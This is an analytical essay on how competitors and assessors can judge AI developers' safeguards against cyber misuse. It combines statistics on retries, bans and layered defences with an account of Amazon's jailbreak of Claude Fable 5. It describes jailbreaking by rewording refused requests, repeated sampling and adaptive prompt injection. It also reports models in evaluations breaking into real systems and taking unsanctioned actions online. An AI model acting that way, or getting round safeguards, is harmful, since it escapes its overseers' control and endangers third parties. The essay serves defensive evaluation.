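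Each company also used tests it had developed while working on its own models. Such tests can favour the company that developed them, or count against it if they target weaknesses it already knew about. But because both companies had agreed to the exchange, their contracts did not prevent them from testing each other's models. Two companies that wanted to compare cyber defences could use the same arrangement but leave the safeguards on.

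OpenAI and Anthropic don't appear to have carried out another cooperative assessment in 2026. The closest they came was after OpenAI published details of the July incident in which its models broke into Hugging Face. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes how the company used those details to build simulated scenarios and ran its own models through them. This is a useful way to learn from a competitor's failure, but the scenarios were about models that attack systems unasked, and Anthropic used them to examine Claude, so they didn't assess OpenAI's defences against misuse.

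### Who the assessors answer to

An assessor that depends on the developer for money or future access has a reason to be lenient. Anthropic's scaling policy addresses this in its rules for outside review of its Risk Reports. The reviewing organisation, the people who do the review and their superiors must not have a financial stake in Anthropic. The reviewers and their superiors also must not have a close personal relationship with anyone at the company. Anthropic adds that reviewers should not be teams whose revenue, reputation and success depend entirely on continued work for it and similar companies. The policy also requires reviewers to know how tests of dangerous capabilities can give misleading results.

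The reviewers see nearly everything in the report, because Anthropic removes from their copy only what it must to comply with the law or protect its legal rights. It asks them to comment publicly within 30 days. They must keep confidential information secret but may otherwise publish what they like, including complaints about how Anthropic treated them. They also judge whether the redactions in the public version are reasonable, which helps a competitor who can't know whether a redacted passage contains a trade secret or reveals a weakness.

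Anthropic's reviewers assess a written report. Anthropic expects to spend some time answering their questions, but the policy doesn't guarantee them a model to attack or logs to search. A review is compulsory only when a report has significant redactions and covers a model that has crossed the threshold for automated AI research, so a great advance in hacking ability alone would not require one. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, which must approve the choice of reviewers, can ask for a review at other times. Anthropic calls the practice an experiment because no well-established organisations do this kind of work.

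A government institute doesn't depend on fees from the companies it tests, which is one reason to give its findings more weight than a contractor's. However, the UK AI Safety Institute, since renamed the AI Security Institute, explained in *AI Safety Institute approach to evaluations* that it keeps its methods confidential to prevent manipulation of the tests, and that it publishes only a selection of its results. A competitor therefore can't assume that a model passed because no bad result has been published.

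In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed that AI companies host embedded evaluators, outside assessors who work within the company. He committed Anthropic to doing so whatever its rivals did, and Sam Altman pledged that OpenAI would match this. Embedded evaluators could catch failures that visiting testers miss. For example, an embedded evaluator with access to Anthropic's settings and logs might have noticed within a week that the company's biological classifiers were off for contractors' traffic, provided that the evaluator was free to choose what to examine.

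Evaluators who spend months working alongside a company's staff may also come to share its view of what is good enough. The value of the pledges to a rival will depend on whether evaluators can choose what to study and publish unfavourable findings without the company's approval.

### Keeping the tests themselves safe

Testing a dangerous model can itself cause harm. On 30 July 2026, Anthropic reported three incidents in which Claude models had got into real computer systems during evaluations, after a mistake in an outside partner's test environment left them connected to the internet. A few days later, the UK institute reported that Mythos 5 had taken unauthorised actions online during a test that deliberately gave it internet access. In one of the institute's evaluations, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol also took two unsanctioned actions while looking for a way into the simulated network it was meant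 to attack. According to OpenAI, the institute thinks a possible contributing cause was that nobody had explicitly told the agents how they were allowed to use the internet.

Anthropic paused outside cyber evaluations of its unreleased models. By 31 August it had resumed them, under conditions that it now asks every organisation testing such models with reduced cyber safeguards to accept:

- The test runs in a hardened, isolated environment, by default with no internet access, and the partner checks the configuration before every evaluation.
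- Before the real test, the partner has the model try to escape from the environment under close human supervision, and confirms that the task can be solved, because a model facing an impossible task is more likely to look for a way round it.
- The instructions set out which targets and actions are allowed. They should tell the model not to use the internet, instead of telling it that it has none.
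- A monitor follows the model's reasoning, actions and network traffic, and ends the run if it goes outside the permitted scope.

These conditions make testing slower and more expensive, and small organisations may struggle to meet them. They apply to assessors who get an unreleased model with reduced safeguards to learn what the missing layer was blocking. A competitor testing Claude Fable 5 with its ordinary safeguards on can still do everything described in the previous section. During the pause, Anthropic's partners lost some of the access that makes cooperation worthwhile, and a company that wanted to avoid scrutiny could in principle cite safety to justify a much longer pause. Anthropic restored access in about a month and says it plans to work with METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, on an independent review of the incidents.

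### What a rival can use

The failures are the most useful part of this material to a competitor. If an independent team with the developer's help finds a universal jailbreak in six hours, the competitor knows that the safeguards would not have stopped a similar team at that time, even if it doesn't know how the jailbreak worked. A finding that the safeguards held is less useful unless it includes the number of testers, the hours they spent and the access they had.

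Comparing two companies is harder, even when testers have recorded how long they took to break each one's model, because luck has a large effect on how long a search takes. If testers have the same chance of success in every hour, and need 6 hours on average to break one model and 12 to break another, they will break the second within 6 hours about 39 per cent of the time. An assessor would have to repeat the search with several teams before a difference between the two times meant much.

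The UK AI Security Institute is better placed than anyone to make such a comparison. It has tested models from OpenAI and Anthropic, and in May 2026 it announced a collaboration with Microsoft that includes testing safeguards. It could give several companies' models to the same teams for the same number of hours and publish the times without describing any attacks. So far it has published much less than that, because some of the companies' information is confidential and it is cautious about disclosing its own methods.

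OpenAI's competitor clause requires rigorous confirmation that another developer lacks comparable safeguards. A published finding that experts had broken a rival's defences within hours would not be enough, because the institute broke OpenAI's own in a similar time. OpenAI would need results from tests that put equal effort into breaking both. Anthropic's duty to match a better safeguard requires only strong evidence about one measure. A cooperative test of a single layer could provide that evidence if the developer that commissioned it let the assessor publish the results.

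## Judging a defence that works only some of the time

A safeguard that blocks 99 per cent of harmful attempts stops nearly everyone who tries once, but only a little over a third of people who try 100 times. A competitor assessing a rival's block rate therefore has to work out what an attacker could do with the attempts that get through, and what the attacker would lose from those that fail.

### Retries

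Call the block rate q, and suppose an attacker makes n attempts at the same request. If every attempt has the same chance of success and no attempt affects another, the chance that at least one gets through is

1 − q^n.

If a defence blocks each attempt independently with probability q = 0.99, the chance that at least one gets through passes 50 per cent at 69 attempts and 95 per cent at 299. With q = 0.9 it passes 50 per cent at 7 attempts, and with q = 0.999 at 693. For each extra nine in the block rate, the attacker needs about ten times as many attempts. That may not be much of an obstacle, because a short program can make them and, at an assumed 10 cents each, 299 attempts cost about $30.

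Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, measured the effect of repeating requests to Llama 2, a small and now old open-weight model. The model answered none of 50 harmful requests when each was sent once, without a jailbreak. They then sent each request 100 times in the same words. A grader that looked only for typical refusal phrases counted at least one success for every request. A stricter grader, which also checked whether the answer was specific and convincing, counted at least one success for 25 of them.

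Even 25 may be too many, since repeating a request gives the grader more chances to make a mistake. Suppose a grader wrongly counts 1 harmless answer in 100 as a success, independently each time. After 100 tries at each request, it will have recorded at least one false success on about 63 per cent of requests. The test also had no classifier, and nobody was closing accounts, so it shows how unreliable trained refusals can be, not how a commercial product would perform.

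### When attempts are not independent

Some requests are harder to block than others, and attackers reuse what works. The table compares three imaginary safeguards that would all score 99 per cent in a test that sent each request once.

| Where the 1 per cent that gets through comes from | Result after 299 tries at every request |
|---|---|
| Every request has a 1 per cent chance on every try | About 95 per cent of requests succeed |
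| One request in ten has a 10 per cent chance on every try, and the rest have none | About 10 per cent of requests succeed |
| One wording in 100 works on every request, and the other wordings never work | A 95 per cent chance of finding a wording that unlocks everything |

An attacker who needed answers to ten different requests would have to make 1,000 attempts on average against the first safeguard. Against the third, the attacker would need 100 attempts on average to find the wording that works and 9 more to use it on the remaining requests. Anyone who then got the wording from a friend would need only 10 attempts. An average block rate does not show these differences, and it is most misleading when a reusable jailbreak exists.

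Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, allow for differences in difficulty by giving each request its own chance of success. They assume that these chances follow a beta distribution, a family of curves that can place most requests near zero and a few much higher. If a tester has made n tries at each request, the share that would succeed within a larger number N is then roughly

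1 − (1 − share that succeeded within n tries) × (n/N)^α,

where α, which they estimate from the data, describes how quickly further tries pay off. For example, if 40 per cent of requests succeeded within 100 tries and α were 0.4, about 76 per cent should succeed within 1,000. In their experiments, forecasts from 100 tries missed the actual result at 1,000 by 1.66 percentage points on average, compared with 12.04 for a simpler method.

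Feng and colleagues also found that one attack on GPT-4.1-mini did worse than another on the first try but overtook it by the fifteenth. The ranking of two companies' safeguards could reverse in the same way. Suppose company A's safeguards always fail on 2 requests in 100 and never on the others, while company B's fail 1 per cent of the time on every request. On the first try, B blocks 99 per cent of requests and A blocks 98 per cent. After 100 tries at each request, 63 per cent of requests have succeeded at least once against B, but still only 2 per cent against A.

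Researchers disagree about how far such forecasts can be trusted. Feng and colleagues' formula is a power law, so every tenfold increase in tries shrinks the share of unanswered requests by the same factor. *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (2025) cites earlier work that found power laws in repeated attempts at mathematical problems and jailbreaks. But *Escaping Alignment* (2026) reports that jailbreak success does not follow a clean power law. A competitor could reasonably use a forecast to decide whether more testing is worth the money, but it shouldn't present the forecast as a measurement.

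Attackers who revise a prompt after each failure don't make independent attempts either, and the evidence on how much revising helps them is mixed. For one family of attacks in *A Red-Team Study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 Models* (2026), 247 of the 477 successes against Claude Fable 5 came at the first step, and the yield had fallen sharply by the third step. Someone who has failed several times may therefore gain less from another try than the retry formula implies.

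Attacks designed to beat a particular defence can succeed much more often than generic ones. *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) tested two defences against prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that a model reads. A fixed set of attacks succeeded as little as 1 per cent of the time, but attacks adapted to the defences by a search succeeded more than 95 per cent of the time. *Beyond Pattern Matching* (2026) argues that a detector that does 10 per cent better on a fixed benchmark is typically not measurably harder for an adaptive attacker to evade. This assumes the attacker can see inside the model or find out exactly what the detector flags. Ordinary customers can't see inside a commercial model, though they can learn something from which requests fail.

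### Attacks that need many steps

A low block rate can be useful if the attacker needs the model's help repeatedly. Suppose an intrusion has ten steps that all require the model's help, and safeguards block half of all requests independently. With one try per step, the attacker completes the intrusion about 0.1 per cent of the time. But with five tries per step, the attacker has about a 97 per cent chance of passing any one step and about a 73 per cent chance of completing all ten.

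In this example, nearly all the protection comes from the limit on tries. If each refusal sent the attacker back to the first step, getting through all ten steps in a row would take 2,046 requests on average. An attacker who can repeat the refused step needs only 20. A developer that wants its refusals to give more protection therefore has to make them set the attacker back, for instance by ending the session or slowing the account down. Delay may also help the victim's defenders, who have more time to notice an intruder stuck halfway through their network.

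An attacker can also complete some of the steps with their own skills or another company's model. If they need help with only three of the ten, their chance of getting past the safeguard on all three, with one try each, is 12.5 per cent. A moderate safeguard therefore protects less when other capable models are easy to misuse.

In 2025, Anthropic applied a version of the multi-step argument to the weapons-related misuse that its new protections were meant to prevent. It expected attackers to need dozens of queries over weeks or months, so it was most concerned about universal jailbreaks. Like the "reliably, sustainably circumvent" test, this reasoning fits long intrusions better than requests for a single exploit.

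### Account bans

Bans make retries expensive. Suppose each attempt succeeds with probability p, each failure leads to a ban with probability b, and the attacker stops at the first success. If attempts are independent, the chance that one account succeeds before the developer closes it is

p / (p + (1 − p) × b).

If each attempt has a 1 per cent chance of success, an attacker who keeps trying is certain to succeed eventually unless the developer bans the account. If each failure also carries a 10 per cent chance of a ban, one account succeeds about 9 per cent of the time. At least one of ten accounts succeeds about 62 per cent of the time, provided the developer can't link them. With a 50 per cent chance of a ban, those figures fall to about 2 per cent and 18 per cent.

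The price of an account therefore matters as much as the speed of the ban. At a 10 per cent chance of a ban, the attacker goes through about 10.9 accounts on average. If each costs $20 to open, the attacker spends roughly $220. With a non-refundable charge of $500 per account, the total would be about $5,450, which might deter a petty criminal but not an intelligence service.

A developer can't simply ban everyone after the first suspicious request, because so few customers are attackers. If 100 of a million accounts belonged to attackers, a monitor that flagged 90 per cent of the attackers and 1 per cent of everyone else would flag 90 attackers and about 10,000 honest customers. Fewer than 1 in 100 flagged accounts would be malicious. *Why AI safety controls are not very effective*, a 2026 New York Times article republished by The Spokesman-Review, reports that experts doubt this layer of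 defence because companies have to watch an enormous volume of activity and are wary of barring legitimate users.

Bans also work badly against someone with a good jailbreak, because few of their requests fail. In the earlier example of a ten-step intrusion, if a jailbreak works on 75 per cent of requests and each failure carries a 10 per cent chance of a ban, a single account would complete all ten steps about 72 per cent of the time. With the same chance of a ban but a success rate of 1 per cent per request, it would almost never finish.

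### What zero successes prove

If a share p of possible attacks works, a tester who tries n of them at random will find none that work with probability (1 − p)^n. For 1,000 attempts, that probability is 5 per cent when p is about 0.3 per cent. So if all 1,000 fail, the tester can say with 95 per cent confidence that at most about 0.3 per cent of attacks drawn in the same way would succeed. Statisticians call this the rule of three because the bound is close to 3/n when n is large.

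The AI Security Leaderboard's random search could have missed many combinations that work against Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, which withstood it. Timm and colleagues drew from more than 100 million combinations, and 0.3 per cent of 100 million is 300,000. The true number may well be zero, but the random search alone can't establish that. If the rate were 0.3 per cent, an attacker drawing from the same pool would have an even chance of finding a working combination within 231 tries.

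The rule doesn't apply to tests in which people learn as they go. In January 2026, Anthropic reported that red-teamers had found no universal jailbreak of its latest defences after more than 1,700 hours and 198,000 attempts, according to CNAS's *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026). Three divided by 198,000 is about 0.0015 per cent, but that figure would be meaningless as a bound because the testers built on earlier attempts and dropped ideas that didn't work, so their attempts were not random draws. Their failure is evidence about people with similar skills, methods and time.

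The UK AI Security Institute developed a better attack within weeks, in February, and CNAS describes it as the strongest jailbreaking approach to date. CNAS also reports, citing Anthropic's model card for Fable 5, that the institute jailbroke the model within hours for single exchanges and within days for longer agentic work. Anthropic wrote at the end of June that nobody had found a universal jailbreak for Fable 5, so it presumably judged that the institute's technique covered too few kinds of request to count as universal.

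The result of zero also depends on what the tester counts as a success. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026), a paper on Anthropic's safeguards, describes a test in which red-teamers had to get detailed answers to eight harmful requests with one strategy. An answer counted if it earned at least half the score of an answer from the unprotected model. As with FAR.AI's cut-off, a near miss, such as 45 per cent on all eight requests, would not have counted as a success.

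### Whether partial protection counts

Simon Willison, a programmer who writes about AI security, takes the strict view. In *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, he is deeply suspicious of products that claim to catch 95 per cent of attacks, because in web application security "95% is very much a failing grade". He was writing about prompt injection, but the reasoning also applies to any attacker who can keep looking for the other 5 per cent. The security specialist Bruce Schneier was similarly dismissive of the safeguards against misuse of Fable 5. In *Anthropic's Fable 5 Model Jailbroken Within Days* (2026), he remarked only that someone had got round the model's restriction within days, and did not discuss how much an attacker would have gained.

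Others are less absolute. Matt Fredrikson, a computer scientist who runs Gray Swan, told The New York Times that determined individuals can get past guardrails, "sometimes without significant effort". Timm and colleagues hold that any universal jailbreak in a severe domain is a reason to improve the safeguards, without claiming that the existing ones are worthless.

On narrower problems, a defence can stop every attack it is tested against. *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) tested nine set-ups meant to stop a model from revealing secrets. Every defence that relied on the model to protect itself eventually failed against an attacker that adapted over hundreds of rounds. A separate program that checked each answer before the user saw it let no secrets through in 15,000 attacks. But developers can specify exactly what such a program should look for, which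 they can't do for a classifier that judges dual-use requests.

Under the strict view, every developer's defences against cyber misuse would probably count as inadequate. Xander Davies of the UK AI Security Institute reported that his team had jailbroken every system it tested. But he also found, in *State of Jailbreaks* (2025), that the time needed had risen from 10 minutes to 7 hours for some models within six months. A judge who treats a 10-minute jailbreak and a 7-hour one as the same failure ignores information that would distinguish a careful competitor from a careless one.

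Anthropic defends the layered view in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). It concedes that no layer is perfect and that making a model fully resistant to jailbreaks is probably impossible. But it argues that its classifiers make a successful jailbreak hard to produce, and that other layers limit the damage if one succeeds. Ben Hayum of CNAS likewise thinks that what matters is how much risk a jailbreak creates.

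The argument is strongest when failed attempts leave evidence. If a defence blocks 99 per cent of attempts and each attempt is independent, an attacker is refused 99 times on average before the first success. If investigators had only a 5 per cent chance of noticing each refusal, they would still notice the attacker before that first success about 83 per cent of the time, though they might not act in time to prevent it.

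The case for layered defences is weakest where it assumes that the layers fail independently. An Anthropic spokesperson told The New York Times that "bypassing one doesn't bypass the others." That is true of some attacks but not all, so a competitor shouldn't simply multiply the layers' failure rates. If two layers each let through 10 per cent of attacks, 1 per cent get past both when the failures are independent, but 5.5 per cent do when the correlation between the failures is 0.5.

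Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026), in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, tested this with seven safeguards around a small, older open-weight model. Combining the layers' separately measured failure rates underestimated how many attacks got through the whole system in every comparison precise enough to show a difference. One classifier cut the success rate of one kind of attack from 74 to 3 per cent, but let through 19 per cent of a second kind that used a thirtieth of the search effort. Adding layers also increased refusals of harmless test requests, which reached 83 per cent in the full system, compared with the 60 per cent predicted from the separate measurements. Commercial safeguards are probably better designed than these, but only a test of the whole system can show whether their layers fail together.

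Clymer and colleagues suggest comparing the time an attacker needs to evade the safeguards with the time the model's help would save, which partly settles the dispute. If a jailbreak takes seven hours, the delay hardly matters to an attacker who would save three weeks of work, but it is a good defence against one who would save only an afternoon. The estimate of evasion time has to include time lost to bans and reflect the attacker's skill, not that of Davies's team.

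This comparison, like the uplift model, fails when a single answer can do serious harm. Anthropic's draft scale for grading jailbreaks lets the company raise the overall rating if one output is dangerous enough by itself, such as a new critical flaw in widely used software, even if the technique is narrow or unreliable. Something close to Willison's standard is right for such outputs. For long operations that need repeated help, it would be a mistake to dismiss a safeguard because it sometimes fails, provided that failures take attackers a lot of effort to produce and the developer soon disables any jailbreak that works repeatedly.

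### Figures to ask a rival for

A competitor can't answer most of these questions from a headline figure such as Anthropic's claim to block one technique on Fable 5 more than 99 per cent of the time. Nguyen and colleagues recommend that testers define success explicitly, give each attack the same number of attempts, check their graders and report cumulative failure over repeated tries. To judge cyber safeguards, a competitor needs that information and several other figures.

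| Figure to ask for | What a competitor can work out from it |
|---|---|
| Share of requests that succeed within 1, 10, 100 and 1,000 tries, with results for each request | How much retrying helps, and whether a few requests account for most failures |
| Share of requests that the best single jailbreak unlocks, including on long agentic tasks | Whether one discovery gives an attacker everything |
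| Number of testers, their skill, hours and access, and whether they could adapt to the defences | Which attackers the result applies to |
| Number of attempts behind any finding of zero, how the testers chose them, and how often the grader misses real successes | How high the true success rate could still be |
| Usefulness of jailbroken answers compared with the unprotected model's | How much capability an attacker keeps |
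| Results for each layer and for all layers together, under the same attacks | Whether the layers fail together |
| Failed attempts and hours before a ban, and the cost of a replacement account | What retries cost the attacker |
| Time from the discovery of a jailbreak to its repair, and the results of new variants afterwards | How long a jailbreak stays useful |
| Share of legitimate security requests refused and honest accounts closed | What the protection costs defenders |

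## A worked case: Amazon's finding on Claude Fable 5

In June 2026, Amazon's researchers found a way round some of the cyber safeguards on Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, and Amazon warned US officials. The government imposed export controls, and Anthropic shut the model off for all users for nearly three weeks. How much the finding proved is disputed, partly because most public information about it comes from Anthropic or from an expert to whom Anthropic showed Amazon's report.

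### Investor, seller and competitor

Amazon makes the Nova AI models, which Cisco lists alongside Claude on its leaderboard. It also sells Claude through its cloud business, Amazon Web Services, and supplies much of Anthropic's computing, according to Tom's Hardware's *US government warned Anthropic that Fable 5 had been jailbroken* (2026). GeekWire reports that Amazon has invested $13 billion in Anthropic since 2023 and plans to invest up to $20 billion more. Both companies belong to the Frontier Model Forum.

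A ban on Fable 5 would remove a competitor to Nova, but it would also threaten Amazon's investment in Anthropic and its cloud sales. Amazon therefore had good reason not to exaggerate. This makes its warning more credible than one from a company that only competes with Anthropic, but it doesn't establish whether the flaw was serious.

### From release to return

Anthropic launched Fable 5 on 9 June as a model it had "made safe for general use". According to *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026), the fullest account of what followed, Amazon promptly told Anthropic about the bypass. On 11 June, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned it to White House officials on a call arranged for another purpose. The officials encouraged him to tell the Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, and he did so that day. Jassy also told Bessent that he was concerned about the cyber capabilities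 of all the most advanced models, including other developers' models.

The account of the White House call comes from two unnamed people familiar with Amazon. Amazon has said only that governments often seek its advice on security risks and that it doesn't share the details. Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) reports that at least five other companies also called officials that evening and the next morning, but doesn't name them or explain what they found.

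| Date (Eastern Time) | Event | How well established |
|---|---|---|
| 9 June | Anthropic releases Fable 5 publicly, and Mythos 5, the same underlying model with fewer safeguards, to a few vetted partners | Documented |
| 11 June | Jassy tells Bessent about the bypass | Unnamed sources |
| 12 June, 1 p.m. | Officials give Anthropic 90 minutes to take both models down | An unnamed source at Anthropic |
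| 12 June, 5:21 p.m. | Anthropic receives the export-control order | Documented |
| 12 June, about 10 p.m. | Anthropic has taken both models offline for everyone | Shutdown documented; hour from press reports |
| 26 June | The government approves the return of Mythos 5 to some US organisations | Documented |
| 30 June | The government lifts the controls | Documented |
| 1 July | Anthropic restores public access to Fable 5 | Documented |

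The order required Anthropic to get government approval before giving either model to anyone abroad or to any foreign national in the United States, including its own foreign employees. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it disabled both models for everyone. Charlie Bullock of the research group LawAI told Herrera and Nolan that the order was on "very shaky legal ground", because it relied on powers that Congress had not designed for publicly accessible AI systems.

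### Where the accounts conflict

It is unclear whether the government had asked Amazon to test Fable 5. Nolan (2026), in *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down*, cites a Politico source who said that officials had asked Amazon for feedback on the model. In the later account by Herrera and Nolan, Jassy raised the matter himself. Both could be true if officials had made a general request and Jassy passed on the result during an unrelated call. The answer affects how we should see Amazon's role, because responding to a request is different from volunteering a complaint about a competitor.

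The two sides also disagree about whether Anthropic refused to act. David Sacks, a White House adviser, wrote on 13 June that a trusted partner of both Anthropic and the government had broken through Fable 5's guardrails. According to Sacks, the administration asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and Amodei declined. Sacks presented this as "what I believe to be true" after conversations with people inside and outside government, so it isn't clear how much he knew first-hand.

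Other officials gave similar accounts anonymously. One person familiar with the administration's thinking told Axios that Anthropic had at first insisted there was no real issue and that it would do nothing (*They screwed us*, 2026). A source close to Anthropic replied that the company had not refused to resolve the matter.

The accounts also differ on timing. An official told Axios that the administration spent hours early on Friday trying to get Anthropic to pull the model. Anthropic's source said the government called at 1 p.m. with the 90-minute deadline and gave no details of the threat. Anthropic probably argued that the bypass was trivial, and officials may have taken this as a refusal. Training and testing a new classifier takes much longer than 90 minutes, so withdrawing the model was the only realistic way to meet the deadline.

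It is also uncertain whether the government approved the release. According to Axios, Anthropic claims that officials explicitly approved it. In an earlier Axios article, a source close to the company said only that Anthropic had notified the government several times and the government had not objected. Anthropic has also said publicly that it worked with the government to test Fable 5's safeguards before launch, but the government could have taken part in those tests without approving the release.

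The most serious allegation concerns China. Albergotti (2026), in *White House’s export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access*, cites one unnamed person as saying that the White House acted partly because it suspected a China-linked group of having accessed Mythos, the restricted version. Nolan attributes a different claim to the same outlet, that officials suspected such a group of using Amazon's bypass. The updated text of Albergotti's article does not support Nolan's version, because it refers to access to Mythos and says it is unclear which organisation gained access, or how. An Anthropic spokesperson said that the White House had not raised Chinese access in its conversations about the bypass and the export controls.

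The suspicion may go back to an earlier dispute over Anthropic's partners. According to Axios, the White House had threatened export controls a couple of weeks earlier, when it learned that a foreign organisation with ties to the Chinese Communist Party could use Mythos. A source close to Anthropic said the company had cut off a global telecom firm without needing such a threat. Herrera and Nolan, citing The Washington Post, report that the National Security Agency was already pushing for emergency export controls before Fable 5 came out.

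If these reports are right, the government had reasons to act that were unrelated to Fable 5's safeguards, so a competitor shouldn't use the shutdown to judge how serious Amazon's finding was.

### What the bypass gave access to

Everyone agrees that Amazon's researchers got Fable 5 to identify software vulnerabilities. In one case, the model also produced code showing how to exploit a vulnerability. People disagree about whether this was dangerous.

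Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), published on the day of the order, called the bypass narrow and the flaws few, minor and already known. Officials had given the company only verbal evidence, but it had seen a report that it believed was the basis for the order. Anthropic objected that if every company had to recall a model over a finding like this, nearly all new releases would stop.

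By 30 June, Anthropic was distinguishing between minor, narrow harmful and universal jailbreaks. A minor jailbreak gets an answer within the classifiers' safety margin, which they block only as a precaution. Anthropic classed every jailbreak of Fable 5 reported by then as minor, including Amazon's.

Katie Moussouris, who runs Luta Security, largely agreed after Anthropic showed her the report. In an Atlantic article quoted by Willison (2026), she says that Fable 5 refused one request about deliberately insecure code but complied when the researchers reworded it, and that they then did some further steps by hand. She thought the model was doing what it should for defenders. Moussouris said Anthropic was not paying her. Although Anthropic chose her, she is the only named outsider in these accounts who had read the report.

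Anthropic's description of a minor jailbreak fits the model's refusal better than Zvi's claim, in *The Once And Future Fable #3*, that it was not a jailbreak at all. If a model's safeguards block a request and rewording it gets the help anyway, the user has bypassed them, even if the help is harmless.

The exploit code is the weakest point in Anthropic's case. Anthropic says that Fable 5's safeguards should block the automatic generation of exploits, with no exception for exploits that other models can write. The safeguards should therefore probably have blocked the answer containing the code, unless the code was too basic to count as an exploit. Anthropic's statement of 12 June didn't mention the code. Its post of 30 June did, but still described everything the technique got Fable 5 to do as routine defensive work.

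Sacks argued, according to Tom's Hardware, that a bypass that lets people operate a cyberweapon can hardly be minor. He would be right if the technique gave access to the abilities that led Anthropic to restrict Mythos, but nothing in the public descriptions of Amazon's report shows that it did. Officials felt that Amazon's findings were enough to prove a national security concern, according to a summary of Politico's reporting by the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals.

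### Whether other models would have done the same

Anthropic defended itself mainly by comparing Fable 5 with other models. It found that Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, among others, could identify the same vulnerabilities. All eight models it tested could also produce the exploit demonstration. Five of them were Anthropic's own, including Claude Haiku 4.5, one of its smaller models.

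The government was comparing what the models could do at their best, while Anthropic was comparing what they did on Amazon's examples. An administration official told Axios that other models were not national security threats because they didn't surpass the level Mythos had set. Both comparisons could be correct, because a good model and an excellent one can perform equally well on an easy task.

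Anthropic's comparison would settle the matter only if the task were hard enough to separate Mythos from other models. Suppose every model can find a simple flaw planted in a short program, but only Mythos can find a subtle one in a widely used operating system. Tests on the simple flaw would show no difference between the models, even if Amazon's technique worked just as well on the subtle one. Someone would have to use the technique on Fable 5 with difficult targets and compare the results with those of Mythos 5 and rival models. If Fable 5 found only what the rivals found, Anthropic's argument would be much stronger. Anthropic's post says that the reported technique exposed no ability unique to Mythos, but the tests it describes reproduced the results in Amazon's report.

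The models would also need to start with the same information. Finding a flaw in a million lines of code is much harder than confirming one in a file the tester has already picked out. If the testers gave the rival models hints that Amazon's researchers had not given Fable 5, the results would overstate the rivals' ability to find flaws.

Success rates matter too, because "could identify" may mean once in ten attempts or every time. If Fable 5 found a certain kind of flaw in 90 per cent of runs and another model found it in 10 per cent, an attacker who scanned 1,000 programs, each with one such flaw, would find about 900 with Fable 5 and 100 with the other. The weaker model might also report many flaws that don't exist, which the attacker would have to sort from the real ones. Anthropic's post doesn't give the number of runs, the success rates or the number of false alarms. A model that succeeded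 in three runs out of three could still have a true success rate as low as 37 per cent, at 95 per cent confidence.

Finally, the tester has to specify which version of the rival product it used. An attacker can't get access to a model that helps only vetted security firms as easily as one that helps anyone with an account. On 12 June, Anthropic said that other public models could find the flaws without a bypass, which is the right condition for the comparison. In the results it published on 30 June, it named the models but didn't say whether their ordinary safeguards were on. A rival could check by running Amazon's examples through a normal customer account, if it could get the report.

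### The repair and its price

Anthropic worked with the government to train a new classifier to block the behaviour described in Amazon's report. According to Anthropic, it stops the specific technique in over 99 per cent of cases, and the few answers that get through may lack the detail an attacker would need. When the classifier blocks a request, Fable 5 notifies the user and passes the request to Opus 4.8.

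Anthropic says Opus 4.8 is one of the models that can find the same vulnerabilities. If Opus 4.8's safeguards allow the request, a user blocked by the classifier may still get much the same help. This arrangement makes sense if the aim is to restrict only what Fable 5 can do better than other models, but it would do little to reassure an official who thought the original answers were dangerous in themselves.

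The 99 per cent figure is Anthropic's own. Anthropic doesn't state in its post how many attempts the figure covers or how much their wording varied. By the rule of three, supporting such a figure with 95 per cent confidence would take about 300 independent attempts, all blocked.

The figure also covers only the specific technique. Amazon's researchers had succeeded partly by rewording their requests, so a more useful test would include wordings that Anthropic had not used to train the classifier.

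Anthropic cites only one outside check, by the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which tests AI models for the US Department of Commerce. Anthropic reports that CAISI's researchers tested the old and new safeguards and agreed that both were "extraordinarily strong". CAISI's verdict is known only in Anthropic's words, and Anthropic doesn't claim that CAISI confirmed the 99 per cent figure. *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* (Poireault, 2026) attributes both claims to Anthropic.

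If Anthropic has reported CAISI's verdict accurately, it is awkward for the government, because CAISI belongs to the department that issued the export-control order and its researchers thought highly of the safeguards that Amazon had bypassed. The researchers may have been judging how well the safeguards worked overall, while the officials were reacting to one failure.

The fix made Fable 5 less useful to ordinary programmers. Anthropic acknowledges that the new classifier flags harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging, but gives no figure. If it wrongly flagged one extra request in 200, someone who made 100 requests a day would lose Fable 5's help about once every two days. Many users had already complained that the safeguards were too broad.

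Interrupting some debugging was worth it if the bypass could have led to abilities that only Mythos has. But if Moussouris is right, Anthropic made its model less useful to defenders in order to block help that attackers could get elsewhere. She told Axios that AI models need to give defenders exactly this kind of help, or defence won't keep up with attackers.

### Later tests and the search for a shared scale

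FAR.AI's search in July found no universal jailbreak of Fable 5, but this has little bearing on the dispute with the government because the search left out dual-use requests, the kind Amazon's finding was about. The UK AI Security Institute's jailbreaks of the model show that skilled testers could do more than Amazon's report demonstrated.

A direct test of the repair would have to measure both the block rate on reworded attacks and false alarms on ordinary coding requests. Anthropic has since moved on to Claude Fable 5.2, and its classifiers may also have changed.

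Anthropic blamed part of the confusion on the lack of an agreed way to grade jailbreaks. After the suspension, it began drafting one with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners, and published an early version called the Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale. The scale has five levels, from CJS-0 (informational) to CJS-4 (critical), each meant to be several times more serious than the one below. The level depends on the total of four scores, for capability gained, breadth, ease of use and ease of discovery. The scores in the Frontier Model Forum's later draft cover the same areas.

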